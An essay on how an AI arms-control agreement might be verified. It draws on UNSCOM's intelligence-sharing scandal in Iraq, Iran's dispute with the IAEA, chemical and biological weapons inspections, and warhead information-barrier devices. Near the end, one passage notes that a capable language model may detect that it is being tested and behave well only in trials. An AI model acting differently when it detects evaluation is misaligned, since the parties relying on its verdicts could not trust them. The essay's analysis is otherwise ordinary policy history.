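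The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory soon. One of its analysts has helped design a substitute in which states would use satellites to count each other's missile launchers and bombers. The INF negotiators had a similar idea for SS-25 bases that inspectors could not visit, and the Soviets agreed to open the shelters on request and roll the missiles outside for American satellites to photograph. A similar display could not show what a data center's chips are calculating.

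## Inspectors accused of spying in Iraq and Iran

Soviet diplomats called Western inspectors spies before any had arrived. Iraq made the same charge in the 1990s against UN inspectors already working there, and in January 1999 American officials confirmed part of it. Iran accuses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear programs, of helping the countries that bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. There is no public evidence that the agency's inspectors spied. But inspection can hurt a host even when every inspector is honest, because an accurate record of a site is useful to anyone who plans to attack it.

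### How UN inspectors in Iraq came to depend on spies

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. Iraq accepted the inspections as part of the ceasefire, so it had far less choice than a government negotiating an AI agreement would have.

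A review ordered by the Security Council found that UNSCOM's inspectors had accounted for 817 of the 819 longer-range missiles that Iraq had imported, had overseen or confirmed the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, and had uncovered a biological weapons program that Iraq hid until 1995 (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*).

UNSCOM had no budget of its own. Member states paid the salaries of the inspectors they sent, and its U-2 reconnaissance plane flew from an American base in Saudi Arabia, according to a Responsible Statecraft (2023) article on a book by Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997. Ekeus made inspectors sign a contract promising never to tell their own governments what they found, but he had little means of enforcing it on people whom those governments paid.

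Inspectors in Iraq concluded that the security forces hiding the country's weapons also protected President Saddam Hussein, and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened in to find the weapons would therefore also learn about the president's protection. A data center that serves both companies and an army would pose a similar problem, because checking one customer's work would bring the inspector close to the other's.

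Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 that describes how UNSCOM began recording radio communications. In 1995 Scott Ritter, a former American Marine working as an inspector, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekeus approved the first missions in 1996. UNSCOM could not decode the recordings itself, so it sent them to Britain, Israel and the United States. By September 1996, Ekeus was complaining to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had run three missions and had not received the data from any of them, according to Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter.

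In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. Its technicians replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that relayed Iraqi radio traffic to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Officials called these devices "black boxes", the same nickname used for the sealed seismic stations in 1962. Washington let only two UNSCOM officials see the results: the new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied partial ones. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and see the raw material.

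UNSCOM came to rely on a machine that one state controlled, and received only the output that state chose to release. The host of an AI inspector would worry that the machine sends too much information to its rival, whereas UNSCOM could not tell whether the machine was sending its inspectors enough.

### What American officials confirmed

The Washington Post and the Boston Globe published the first detailed reports of the eavesdropping on 6 January 1999. The Globe's article, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), reported that American officials acknowledged the operation privately but would not discuss it in public. Butler denied that he had let the United States run it. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials conceded the same day that Washington had received intelligence from the inspectors, but called it a byproduct of their work and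 denied any joint effort to overthrow Saddam.

By 8 January, officials had confirmed most of the operation. They said the United States had given UNSCOM whatever was relevant to its work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government, though they said this material had proved to be of little value. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, they defended the operation by saying that UN resolutions asked member states to assist UNSCOM with intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame for giving the same units both jobs.

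This defence has some merit. Ekeus had approved the scanners, and in early 1997 he told members of the Security Council that the search for weapons might also yield information useful for tracking Saddam. But Iraq had agreed to inspections of its weapons, and one state was collecting and keeping information about something else. It would matter little to the host whether this was spying through the inspectors or, as one official called it, a windfall.

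Ritter said that UNSCOM received no briefings on the intercepts between the takeover and his resignation in August 1998. American officials answered that they had cut off only Ritter, because they did not trust him with the material. UNSCOM had no independent way to find out who was right.

### The hidden antennas

On 2 March 1999 Gellman reported a more serious operation, which he said UNSCOM had known nothing about. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi factories and laboratories. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside them to intercept the microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

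That traffic had almost nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. American officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control but accepted it because the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery seemed unlikely.

The evidence is weaker than for the scanners. Gellman relied on anonymous government employees and classified documents. The White House and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story, though CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman insisting that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. Press accounts from January had also contradicted each other. Vest and Madsen (1999) note that one newspaper described a single CIA officer setting up an automated device, while Time reported that several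 military intelligence operatives had planted bugs. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, distinguishes the two operations because UNSCOM knew of the first and officials confirmed it, but neither was true of the second.

Ekeus did not believe the story about the antennas. He said the relays stood outdoors in Iraqi hands and Iraqi counterintelligence agents were "dismantling these stations all the time", so they would have noticed a part that did not belong. If he was right, a host that can take the equipment apart is fairly safe. But if Gellman's sources were right, a hostile and attentive security service had physical access to a simple radio relay for more than two years and missed the antenna. A host's advisers will probably plan for the second possibility, particularly because the computers in an AI inspection would be much more complicated than a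 relay.

According to Gellman, the covert equipment came in with an upgrade that Iraq had agreed to, and the engineer in charge returned repeatedly for "maintenance". An AI inspector would also need repairs, and new versions as models change. The host would have to examine each repair or update as carefully as the original.

According to the NZ Herald, Ake Sellstrom, a Swede who served with UNSCOM, said that some colleagues probably spied for their governments. He remembered one who made too many copies of documents and others who went to their embassies at night. Iraq compiled its own list of alleged spying, *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, which includes inspectors photographing a barracks, a missile and a train carrying military equipment. Iraq was an interested party, and a missile inspector's photograph of a missile is weak evidence of spying. Ekeus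 himself said in 2002 that Washington had sought information on Iraq's conventional forces and on Saddam's whereabouts, though he was unclear about which incidents happened during his tenure, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*.

### Did inspection data guide the bombs?

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq from 16 to 19 December 1998, immediately after UNSCOM withdrew its staff. The best evidence that inspections helped with the targeting is *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999). Arkin, an independent defence analyst, had the target list and had been in touch with almost a dozen officers and analysts familiar with the planning. He wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis of the folders that pilots and missile crews used.

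Of the 100 targets on the list, Arkin counted 49 that belonged to the Iraqi regime, such as palaces, secret police offices and guard barracks, and only 13 connected to banned weapons or missiles. UNSCOM's cameras monitored all the missile factories on the list, and UNSCOM had catalogued the machines that Iraq could not easily replace. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, had insisted on bombing only sites identified with a high degree of certainty, which inspections were well suited to provide.

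Arkin's account is specific and plausible, but his sources were anonymous and he did not publish a folder. Lynch wrote eleven days earlier that it was unclear whether the intercepts had guided the bombing, although it hit several organisations UNSCOM had been investigating. Sellstrom recalled that the allies had bombed some sites a week after inspectors visited them. This fits Arkin's account but could also be coincidence, since the inspectors and the air force were interested in the same places. The United States hit 87 targets, but it also had satellites and other sources, so nobody outside the government can say how many it would have missed without UNSCOM.

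The catalogue of machines is the harder case for anyone designing an inspection, because it became useful for bombing without anyone lying, stealing or hiding an antenna. The inspectors needed it to notice if Iraq moved the machines or used them for banned missiles.

### What the successor changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its organisational plan, United Nations (2000), made most of the staff UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Experts on loan could serve only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. Only the chairman and one office would receive intelligence from governments, and the flow had to be "one-way only". A small share of Iraq's oil export revenue funded UNMOVIC, according to its *Basic facts* (2002), so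 governments no longer paid the inspectors.

These rules address the charge that inspectors work for one state, but they do less about equipment. Although Amorim's panel had recommended that the UN choose and buy monitoring technology independently, the plan was still to obtain equipment in cooperation with governments. No rule could stop Security Council members, including the two states that had bombed Iraq, from using what they read in the new body's reports. Iraq did not let UNMOVIC in until November 2002, under threat of invasion.

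The sealed auditing environment is a guarded room where computers from both sides check the host's records. It also includes a third computer that belongs to neither side. A neutral country could own that computer and still depend on American chips or Chinese components, much as UNSCOM depended on American technicians for its camera relays.

### Iran and the agency

Iran and the IAEA had long been in dispute when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States later joined the attacks, which struck the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan. Iranian officials accused the agency of passing on scientists' names and information about sites. The agency denies this, and no independent evidence for it is public. In late June the Iranian parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency until the country's nuclear sites and scientists were safe, and left decisions on inspections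 to the Supreme National Security Council.

The attackers hardly needed the agency to find the main sites. An Iranian exile group had exposed Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French governments had announced Fordo's existence in 2009 from their own intelligence. Inspectors could have added detail, such as how many centrifuges stood in each hall and how much enriched uranium a site held, and the agency regularly reported much of this to its member states. Inspection data may therefore have helped the attackers, but these facts don't show that it did. Inspection also did not always lead to bombing, since the nuclear power plant at Bushehr was open to inspectors and was not damaged.

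On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. An Iranian general could reasonably conclude that the delay protected the plant.

The sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that by November the agency had not returned to any of the bombed facilities and that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. The agency had last located 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% at the bombed sites. It estimates that this could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire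 : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said on 18 November that he could not confirm that Iran's program was peaceful.

Three days earlier the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had refused access until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He said the request for inspections was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Whatever else lay behind the refusal, this is a fair objection even if every inspector is honest. The United States sits on the agency's board, so it would read an accurate report that a hall at Fordo had survived and learn which bombs had failed.

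The refusal is also a bargaining position, since he tied access to demands on Washington. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi called access Iran's legal obligation. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that on 13 November the agency had asked for "incremental steps" instead of an immediate return to full inspections.

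Keeping inspectors out gives Iran only limited protection. Missing uranium that might be enough for ten weapons is a reason for another attack, and Iran cannot prove that it has not diverted the material without letting inspectors look. A state that closed its data centers after a strike would be in a worse position, because copying and moving model weights takes much less time than moving uranium, and returning inspectors might have no way to tell how many copies existed.

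### What a one-word verdict would remove

An AI inspector that can send out only "pass" or "fail" could not do most of what UNSCOM's inspectors are known to have done, such as copying documents, visiting an embassy or carrying a recorder out in a bag. The host would also handle each outgoing message and could listen for any other radio signal from the room. In Baghdad, the inspectors' authorised radio traffic made any other transmission harder to detect. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained radio bursts that coincided with U-2 flights, but they could not trace them.

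The people who install the system remain a risk. In the hidden-antenna story, the technicians collected the intelligence, and the sealed design still needs foreign taps on the cables, sensors around the building and inspectors who examine randomly chosen equipment. The host could insist on escorting foreign staff and having its own staff do the wiring, as the Soviet Union did with much of the work at Votkinsk, but this would somewhat reduce the other side's confidence.

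The verdict does much less to address the risk that honest data later helps an attack. The table lists what an inspecting party would learn under such an agreement.

| What the inspecting party learns | How it learns it | Would the sealed room hide it? | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address of each data center | The host declares it | No | Small for big sites, which satellites can find |
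| The number of chips at each site | The register of chips | No | Shows which sites matter most |
| Cable routes, entrances and power supply | Visits to install and check taps | No | Shows where in the building to strike |
| Models, code and customers' data | The inspector reads them | Yes, apart from a few bits | Would show what the rival is working on |
| Which site failed a check | The verdict | No | Picks one building out of the list |

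The last row is awkward because the machine's only purpose is to send the verdict. If one of a country's 50 declared data centers fails, the rival learns which building to worry about, and possibly which to bomb. The two sides could agree to report a single verdict for all 50, but this would produce more false alarms, as a single daily verdict would, and someone would then have to find out which site was responsible.

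Withholding the addresses would not work either, because the inspecting party needs them to count the chips, fit the taps and satisfy itself that no other site exists. Having a neutral body keep the list may not solve the problem, since the IAEA is a neutral body and its board includes a state that bombed Iran.

The remaining option is a promise not to attack. India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. Neither country inspects the other's listed sites, so the agreement shows only that rivals will sometimes disclose locations in return for such a promise. The United States and China could add a similar clause to an AI agreement. The clause might not hold in a serious war, but if it protected only declared sites, it would give each host a reason to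 declare them.

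## Trade secrets in the chemical and biological weapons talks

Many of the secrets at risk in the chemical and biological weapons talks belonged to private companies, as they would in an AI agreement, whereas Iraq and Iran were guarding government secrets. The chemical industry helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and lets foreign inspectors into commercial plants. Drug and biotechnology companies objected to adding similar visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that has no inspectors. In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol that would have added inspectors.

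### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned into mustard agent in a single chemical step. Satellite images cannot show which product a plant is making, so verifying the treaty required inspectors inside commercial plants. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical plants, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

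Some American chemical companies made chemical weapons in the First World War and successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War persuaded the industry that military work could ruin its reputation. In 1978 its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, began supporting talks on a ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose, and they preferred helping to shape a treaty to having one imposed on them.

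In September 1989, diplomats met in Canberra with representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. The companies pledged to work for a ban on chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* quotes an Australian delegate who called the pledge the first statement the global industry had ever made "on anything". An industry group then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva, where its experts helped design the procedures for inspecting commercial plants.

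In June 1991 the chemical industry's trade associations asked for more inspection than governments had planned. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The associations proposed random visits to any plant in the world that could make chemical weapons, which would spread the burden and make cheating harder. The US government liked the idea at first, then realised it would open some highly sensitive military sites to routine visits, and its negotiators got the list of eligible sites narrowed. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that protecting military and intelligence secrets had been a much greater problem in the talks than protecting commercial ones.

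### Trial inspections

Governments tried out the rules while they were still negotiating them. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, Britain held six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years to see whether it could prove compliance and still protect its secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summarised the lessons for a workshop whose proceedings appear in Tucker (2002), *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. He said a host could give some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if it prepared the site carefully and set limits. He also found that inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful.

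An American trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested the risk to companies' trade secrets. The organisers told a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant to find out as much as he could. In two and a half days of looking at equipment and reading records, he learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because he had no inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team.

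A skilled visitor can learn a lot from ordinary objects in a plant. Instrument panels may show the exact temperature and pressure of a process, and container labels may identify the ingredients' suppliers and purity. Residue scraped from a valve can reveal what else the company makes on the same equipment.

*The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), published by the National Center for Public Policy Research, which opposed the treaty, cited the trials as evidence that companies stood to lose confidential information. The Office of Technology Assessment expected inspections to add only marginally to a threat that already existed. In a 1992 survey, 8 of 11 chemical companies reported attempts to steal their secrets, and current or former employees took part in 37% of the incidents. Companies that had suffered theft were probably more likely to answer, so the true rate may be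 lower. But bribing an employee is easier than getting a spy onto an international team and hoping that the team visits the right plant.

AI Frontiers makes much the same argument for whole-lab inspection. The argument is stronger for chemical plants, where routine inspections last one to four days, than for AI companies, where inspectors would work all year.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

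The talks and trials led to the managed access rules. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces them.

1. A member state asks for an inspection of a site in another member state, whether or not the host has declared the site. It describes the suspected violation and its evidence. Tucker explains that the treaty's Executive Council of 41 states has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority. Under the MIRI draft treaty on AI, one government's objection would be enough.
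2. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. The team cannot include citizens of either the accusing or the accused state, but the accuser may send an observer.
3. The host accepts the boundary that the accuser drew around the site or proposes another that encloses all of it. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary stands. Meanwhile the inspectors watch the exits and may check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars.
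4. The host must let the team in within 108 hours of its landing. At most declared plants the limit is about 27 hours.
5. Before and during the visit, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present. It can also let the inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings or, in exceptional cases, admit a single inspector to a sensitive area.
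6. If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has nothing to do with the accusation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. It may protect national security, but it may not use this right to hide a violation.
7. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The host sees a draft report and can ask for unrelated confidential information to be kept out of circulation. The report also describes how much access the host gave.

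Step 5 contains an early version of the pass-or-fail verdict, because the analysis shows only whether a banned chemical is in the sample. The step's other limits can hinder the inspectors more. If a site has 20 buildings and the host lets the inspectors choose five, they have a 25% chance of entering the one that matters, unless they know where to look. Step 6 is meant to make up for this, though the inspectors and the host could still disagree over what counts as a reasonable effort.

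### Two thousand plants and no challenge

Routine inspections of declared plants are less intrusive. For chemicals that the treaty rates as a moderate risk, a company gets 48 hours' notice of a visit lasting up to 96 hours. For large plants in the lower-risk categories, it gets 120 hours' notice of a visit lasting up to 24 hours. No site in these groups receives more than two routine visits a year. The inspectors check the company's declaration of what it makes and uses, and they do not need details of the process. The company can ask them to analyse all samples on the premises, and the treaty's confidentiality annex is as binding as its main articles.

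The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body, carried out more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014 and visited more than 2,000 industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. Companies have evidently tolerated the visits, although the law gives them little choice. It is harder to say how many secrets they have lost. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a company often discovers a theft only when a foreign rival starts selling a similar product for less.

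In a paper for the treaty's first review conference in 2003, the OPCW reported that members still had not agreed on how to keep samples confidential once they left the site, despite intense negotiation. The US Senate had already approved the treaty on the condition that samples taken in the United States would not go abroad.

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Yet by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. Tucker mentions several reasons states held back, including the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. When chemical weapons became an issue in Syria and elsewhere,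 governments sent the OPCW on special missions instead.

The strictest part of managed access has been tried only in exercises, though a right that nobody uses may still deter cheating. Tucker adds that the exercise teams had about ten people, while a real inspection of a large site could need many more. So there is good evidence that companies can tolerate inspectors who check declarations, but very little evidence about what happens when a government believes a rival is cheating and sends inspectors to a site the rival wants to hide.

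### The protocol that failed

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their final draft would have required governments to declare biodefence laboratories, certain production plants, and the most secure laboratories for dangerous germs. A new international body would have made short, announced visits to declared sites chosen at random. It could also have investigated suspected violations and made visits to clear up doubts about a declaration.

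Dando and Whitby (2025), two British specialists in biological arms control, trace this design to earlier agreements, especially the chemical treaty. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, wrote in 2010 that the chemical treaty had become an "albatross around the neck" of the biological talks because so many people saw it as the model.

American drug and biotechnology companies were willing to accept investigations of serious accusations but objected to random visits. They feared that visits would expose their manufacturing methods and the microbes they had bred to make their products, since anyone who took a few living cells could grow more. They also worried that a visit would look like an accusation and scare customers away from a vaccine.

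Visits to biological facilities would also have proved less than visits to chemical plants did. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* explains that weapons work is often indistinguishable from legitimate research and that a laboratory can be cleaned quickly. A company could therefore lose secrets in a visit that would have found nothing even if the company had been cheating.

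Defense agencies also worried that a visitor to a biodefense laboratory could learn which diseases the country had no defense against, since these laboratories study how an enemy might attack. Some of their work was also hard to tell from a weapons program. In September 2001, American journalists revealed that the US government had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory in Nevada, both of which it described as defensive research.

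On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

Supporters replied that the draft already protected companies by requiring notice of visits and letting the host decide how much visitors saw. Drug companies were also used to inspectors, including foreign ones. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions that British regulators periodically inspected American factories that made certain sterile drugs for sale in Britain, and needed a company's permission to release what they learned. The American drug and biotechnology associations had backed the chemical treaty, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a statement from the ratification campaign.

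This is a good answer to the companies, although a company that admits British regulators gets to sell drugs in Britain, and the protocol offered no comparable reward. It does not address Mahley's other complaint well, because the more freely a host can limit a visit, the less likely the visit is to expose cheating.

The convention still has no inspectors. At the UN in September 2025, President Trump promised an "AI verification system that everyone can trust" for it. The Georgetown article proposes keeping such a system out of laboratories and using it to search published research, purchasing records and governments' annual reports for oddities that people could then ask about. This would avoid most of the espionage problem but leave the system with little data. Of the 113 states that submitted annual reports, 74 restricted access to theirs, so an AI trained on the public ones would have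 only 39. The article also predicts that governments will reject unexplained verdicts and ask who runs the system. At the end of 2025, the members' working group was still discussing a draft recommendation to set up another group on verification.

### Why the chemical inspectors got in

Early involvement by industry helped the chemical weapons talks. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had supported them for nearly 15 years when the treaty opened for signature, and it helped write rules that its members could accept. Drug companies joined the biological weapons talks mainly to limit what others had proposed.

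Companies also stood to gain from the chemical treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined it. Political conditions favored the treaty too, because the Cold War had ended and Iraq had recently used chemical weapons against Iran.

I think the most important difference was that chemical inspectors had a good test. The treaty bans any toxic agent intended as a weapon, but it also lists particular chemicals and sets the quantities above which companies must report them. An inspector can test for a listed chemical and get a yes or no answer without learning what else the plant makes. This is why the visit could still be useful when the host covered so much.

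Biologists had no equally good test. A laboratory may hold a dangerous microbe because somebody is developing a vaccine, and a sample will not show what the microbe is for. Vaynman and Volpe make a similar point about technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike. Involving the drug companies early might have produced a friendlier draft, but inspectors still would not have known what to look for.

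### What an inspector would see at an AI company

An inspector who checked a training run by repeating part of it would need nearly everything that went into it, including the data mixture (the proportions of code, books, web pages and other material that the model learns from) and the algorithms (the methods and settings that the company uses to train it). This would include customer data if the company trains on its users' conversations.

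| What the inspector would see | Closest to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and total computation | Chemical plant | A quantity to compare with an agreed limit |
| Data mixture | Chemical plant, if the rule limits only computation | A recipe that the inspector doesn't need to know to judge the result |
| Algorithms | Biotechnology laboratory | Valuable, short enough to remember, and much the same in permitted and forbidden work |
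| Model weights | Biotechnology laboratory | A copy is the whole product, though it is far larger than an inspector could memorise |
| Customer data | Neither | It belongs to people who had no part in the agreement |

How much an AI company could hide from inspectors depends on the rule they are checking. A limit on computation resembles a limit on tonnes of a listed chemical, and the company could in principle conceal its training recipe as a chemical company conceals its process. Under a rule against training a model for a particular purpose, such as designing weapons, the inspector would have to understand the work to know what it is for, as a visitor to a biotechnology laboratory does. The company could not then hide its data mixture, because the inspector would need it as evidence of the model's purpose. A large share of material on viruses, for example, might indicate a medical model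 or one for designing weapons.

Even a simple limit on computation shares a weakness with the chemical lists. Daley notes that better algorithms can produce a forbidden capability from a permitted amount of computing. A chemist can likewise invent an agent that is on no list, but the chemical treaty bans it anyway because of its purpose, and a limit on computation includes no similar ban.

Customer data comes closest to being a new problem. Chemical companies worried about their customer lists, which show who bought what. People tell a chatbot about their health, their finances and their own companies' plans, and many of them live in countries outside the agreement. An AI company might accept some risk to its own secrets, but it could not accept that risk on its customers' behalf, and in many places privacy law would forbid it from doing so.

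Managed access as used in chemical inspections would also not work for a data center, because a host that logs off its computers hides the only thing worth inspecting. The sealed auditing environment could check a limit on computation with something close to the chemists' yes-or-no test, but to check a rule about purpose, its machine would need the judgement that biological inspectors lacked.

The timetable would not work either, because at a declared plant the host could have about 39 hours between the notice and the inspectors' first look inside. In that time, 10,000 H100 chips could finish a training run that the MIRI draft forbids. Guards at the gate could check trucks but not employees, and an employee could carry the finished model out on a portable drive. Continuous records would be much more useful than surprise visits, which is another reason to prefer taps on the cables.

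AI companies could run their own version of the Luling experiment without waiting for a treaty. A company could give an engineer from outside the project every message that an AI inspector would send out during a training run, along with the public information a rival would have, and see how much of the data mixture and the algorithms the engineer can work out.

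## Machines that both sides must trust: warhead detectors and AI chips

An AI company that ran the Luling experiment on itself would learn what a properly working inspector reveals, but not whether someone had tampered with the inspector. Replacing a foreign official with a machine shifts the distrust to the machine. The host fears that a machine built by its rival will record secrets, and the inspecting party fears that a machine built by the host will show "pass" whatever it measures.

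Engineers at nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this problem since the 1990s, mostly by building information barriers, which show the result and hide the measurement. The devices described here worked as intended in demonstrations, but none advanced beyond that stage.

### Three green lights

Suppose a sealed canister holds 3.5 kilograms of plutonium. Each form, or isotope, of plutonium gives off gamma rays at its own energies, so a detector can work out the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, here 0.072. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in small bursts. Counting the bursts shows that the canister holds 231 grams of plutonium-240. Dividing 231 by 0.072 gives about 3,200 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of more than 3.4 kilograms.

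Weapon designers keep such details secret, so the barrier compares the measurements with limits that both sides agreed on in advance. One light shows whether there is any plutonium, another whether the ratio is below 0.1, as it is in weapons, and a third whether there are more than two kilograms. If all three lights are green, the inspector knows that the canister passed every test but doesn't learn the exact ratio or mass.

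*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how to keep the measurements inside the equipment. The computers have no hard drives, and nobody can rewrite their programs. They hold secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Shielding blocks radio signals, and a separate circuit cuts the power if anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement.

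### From Los Alamos to Sarov

The design came out of the Trilateral Initiative, a project in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under the agency's control. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes that the participants first wanted an instrument that could not pick up secrets, so that inspectors could use it freely. They found none and turned to information barriers. They also decided not to check whether an item had come from a warhead, which would have been much harder to do without revealing the warhead's design.

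American engineers showed a prototype to their partners at Los Alamos in June 1999. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes a later demonstration, in which they measured a classified plutonium item in front of a Russian delegation and showed only its agreed attributes. By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to settling the text of a model agreement, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested. In 2002 the parties declared the project a success and closed it, leaving each country to make its own arrangements with the IAEA. Several years later, Shea was still hoping for the first such arrangement.

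The laboratories continued their work, and Russian engineers at Sarov, a closed nuclear weapons city, built a device under contract to the American laboratories and demonstrated it in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that it showed the right pattern of lights every time, including three green lights for the canister with 3.5 kilograms of weapons-type plutonium. It also shut itself down properly when the operators opened a door, cut the power or pressed the emergency stop.

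The Russians had made a reference source exactly at both limits, with a mass of two kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, but the published account of the three days doesn't mention a measurement of it. That test would have been the most informative, because a small measurement error could have changed the color of two lights. An AI inspector would have the same trouble with a training run just below a limit on computation.

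The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, telephoned their requests and watched a video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video.

This showed that the video was recent, but not what was inside the cabinet. The device had an open mode, which displayed all its data so that observers could check it on plutonium that was not secret, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. Grooves in the side of a canister marked its contents as unclassified. In the design by Langner and colleagues, the measuring equipment receives no information about which mode is on, so it should behave the same way in both. But a dishonest host could add a sensor that detects the grooves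 and make the device measure accurately only when they are present.

An AI inspector might not need a sensor to detect that it is being tested. A capable language model can sometimes tell from what it reads, so good behavior in trials would be weak evidence of how it would behave when inspecting a rival's real records.

### The box that nobody could certify

Engineers distinguish between certification, which assures the host that a device will not leak secrets, and authentication, which assures the inspecting party that its results are genuine. Each makes the other harder. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (2010), Luke, an American who worked on the Sarov device, expects the host to supply the equipment even when both sides design it, because it must meet the host's safety and security rules. The inspecting party then has to authenticate a machine that its rival built. Luke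 calls authentication an open research question.

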